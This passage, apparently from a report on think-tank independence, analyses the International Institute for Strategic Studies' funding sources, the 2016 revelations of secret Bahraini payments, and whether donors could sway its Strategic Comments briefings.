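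There is no sign that trustees or council members edit Comments. If they have any influence, it is more likely to come through the research programmes they encourage and the staff they help to attract.

### Where the money comes from

The institute had a total income of £32.3 million in the year to September 2024:

| Source | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences and lectures | 10.4 | 32% |
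| Research programmes | 7.1 | 22% |
| Japanese endowment for a nuclear arms-control post | 6.0 | 19% |
| Donation for the Middle East office and related research | 3.5 | 11% |
| Membership | 2.1 | 6% |
| Publications | 1.5 | 5% |
| Catering, consultancy and other trading | 1.0 | 3% |
| Investments and other | 0.8 | 2% |

Without the Japanese government's one-off endowment, the institute's income was £26.3 million. Governments gave £8.2 million of this for conferences and £5.8 million for research, or 53% in total. With the endowment included, governments provided 62% of the institute's income. Neither government share includes the £3.5 million for the Middle East office, whose donor is not named in the accounts.

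The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE INTERNATIONAL INSTITUTE FOR STRATEGIC STUDIES* shows only £1.5 million in government grants and contracts for the same year, probably because the charity register counts only British public bodies. If so, foreign governments supplied about £12.5 million of the £14 million for conferences and research.

The share from defence companies is harder to establish, because the accounts don't separate it. The institute publishes a list of funders that gave £100,000 or more, but that isn't enough to calculate a total. Subtracting the government money, the two large donations, and investment and other minor income leaves about £8.2 million, or a quarter of total income, as a rough upper limit. Defence companies' share should be well below that, since the remainder also includes individual memberships, library subscriptions and catering at the London headquarters.

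The institute's publications brought in £1.5 million and cost £4.3 million, including a share of its overheads. Conferences made a surplus of £3 million, so the governments and companies that support them probably help to fund the publications. Strategic Comments is a small part of the institute's publishing, but it is not entirely independent of the conference business.

Funding also affects which subjects get attention. Funders tied £5.4 million of the institute's £7.1 million research income to particular purposes. The programme on South and Central Asia received £1.7 million, while the one on strategy, technology and arms control received £146,000, down from over £1 million the year before. None of the programmes is specifically about AI. The Cyber Power and Future Conflict programme, which received £766,000, held an advanced-technology workshop in Singapore for defence organisations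 from 17 countries.

IISS says its Southeast Asia team contributed to Strategic Comments in 2024, and all of that team's listed research income was restricted. A funder who pays for expertise on Myanmar therefore makes a Comment on Myanmar more likely, even without editing it. Funding might also explain a lack of Comments on AI safety, if few governments have paid the institute to study it.

### The 2016 disclosures about Bahrain

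In December 2016 the Guardian and Bahrain Watch, a group that campaigns for democracy in Bahrain, revealed from leaked documents that the Bahraini royal family had secretly paid the institute millions of pounds. Peter Oborne's Middle East Eye column, *Bahrain and the IISS*, quotes the Guardian's figure of £25 million, or a quarter of the institute's income. In Jadaliyya's *The IISS The Myth and Ethics of Think Tank Independence*, Bahrain Watch's researchers put the total at about £33 million over five years, or a third of income. Oborne thought the share in 2015 was closer to half.

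The best-supported estimate, based on the 2015 accounts, is that Bahrain provided about a third of the institute's income that year. Of the £16.9 million total, £3.5 million was for the Manama Dialogue, the institute's yearly security conference in Bahrain, and for regional seminars. Another £2.2 million was a donation with no stated source. Oborne's sources said it came from Bahrain's foreign ministry. The leaked agreement supports them, because it has Bahrain paying 1.25 million dinars a year for the institute's Manama office, which was almost exactly £2.2 million at 2015 exchange rates. Together the two sums make 34% of income, though Bahrain's share may be slightly lower if other sponsors paid for part of the Dialogue. Oborne's figure of nearly half also includes £1.5 million in research money, but the only evidence that most of it was Bahraini comes from unnamed sources.

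The critics objected to the terms as well as the amount. According to Jadaliyya, both sides had to keep the agreement confidential, and Bahrain could commission private research from the institute if both agreed. Bahrain also had the right of first refusal to host the conference. David Richards, a former head of the British armed forces, was advising both the institute and the Bahraini government.

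The researchers' best evidence of harm concerns the conference. In 2015 Bahrain deported five Yemeni delegates whom the institute had invited, and the institute did not protest publicly. The researchers counted 95 government delegates among the 108 Bahrainis that year, and only one who wasn't pro-government. BuzzFeed News reported that representatives of BAE Systems and Serco were due to attend the 2016 conference. It also reported that the director of the Middle East office had left weeks earlier, but did not establish that the departure was related to the funding.

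The evidence about the institute's publications is weaker. Bahrain Watch's researchers complain that these made only passing reference to Bahrain's "political crisis" after the 2011 uprising. They also cite a Strategic Dossier that recommended a new American and European air-defence system to Gulf states. But arms manufacturers would have gained more from that recommendation than Bahrain would have. The researchers don't show that anyone paid for it, and neither of their examples is a Strategic Comment.

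The institute replied that its accounts met all legal requirements and that every contract has a clause asserting its "absolute intellectual and operational independence". It would not confirm the sums to Middle East Eye. It said the agreement on the Manama Dialogue left it free to set the agenda and choose the participants. The deportations show that this freedom was limited in practice, because Bahrain decided who could enter the country.

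### The rules on independence and what has changed

The institute says it will refuse money that "may impinge on our intellectual and political independence" and that it alone decides the direction and conclusions of its research. It has published two policies, a statement of values and a policy on "financial transparency confidentiality and effectiveness". Staff receive training in both, and the trustees have the final say over donors. The trustees are unpaid, and none had a financial transaction with the institute in 2023 or 2024.

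The institute has often favoured confidentiality over transparency. In 2018 Transparify, which rates think tanks on how openly they report their funding, gave the IISS its lowest rating.

The institute's 2015 accounts included an unexplained donation. The 2024 accounts describe it as "in support of the IISS-Middle East office and related research activities" and value it at £3.5 million, but still don't name the donor. Bahrain is the obvious candidate. If Bahrain made this donation and also paid for the whole Manama Dialogue, which brought in £3.8 million, it contributed £7.3 million in total. That is more than in 2015 but a smaller share of the institute's income, at 28% excluding the Japanese endowment. So the institute has become less dependent on Bahrain, mainly because its total income has grown.

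Bastian Giegerich succeeded John Chipman as the institute's chief executive in October 2023. Chipman, who had run the institute for thirty years, stayed on part-time as executive chairman, partly to reassure "key funders" of continuity.

### Whether donors influence the Comments

No public evidence links a donor to the content of a Strategic Comment. The leaked documents concern a conference and an office, and the critics who studied them most closely made no accusations about the series.

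This is only moderately reassuring, because influence of this kind seldom leaves a public trace. SIPRI explains the general difficulty in its 2026 essay on companies and military AI policy. States insist that they alone will decide the rules, but officials who lack technical knowledge may depend on companies to tell them what is feasible, and so adopt the companies' view even though they formally control the decision. The essay is about governments and arms makers and isn't evidence about the IISS, but its distinction between formal control and independence is relevant to the institute's contract clause. The clause shows that a donor has no right to change a text, but not whether an analyst avoids a subject for fear of losing a grant.

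Donors may not care much about the series. A conference that attracts ministers and more than fifty government delegations gives Bahrain prestige that a short briefing, usually behind a paywall, can't. The institute also sells its analysis to governments and companies that would stop paying if they thought it unreliable, and it lists damage to its reputation among its principal risks. Government money is not unusual in this field either; SIPRI, for example, receives a yearly grant from the Swedish government.

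Readers have most reason to be careful with the Comment on AI infrastructure in the Gulf. Gulf governments want foreign investment in their data centres, and the institute's Middle East programme, which has studied their digital strategies, probably benefits from the £3.5 million donation. This doesn't suggest that the Comment is inaccurate, but it has no byline, so readers can't tell whether its author works in the Manama office. The institute could fix this while preserving anonymity by naming the responsible research programme and its main funders at the end of each Comment.
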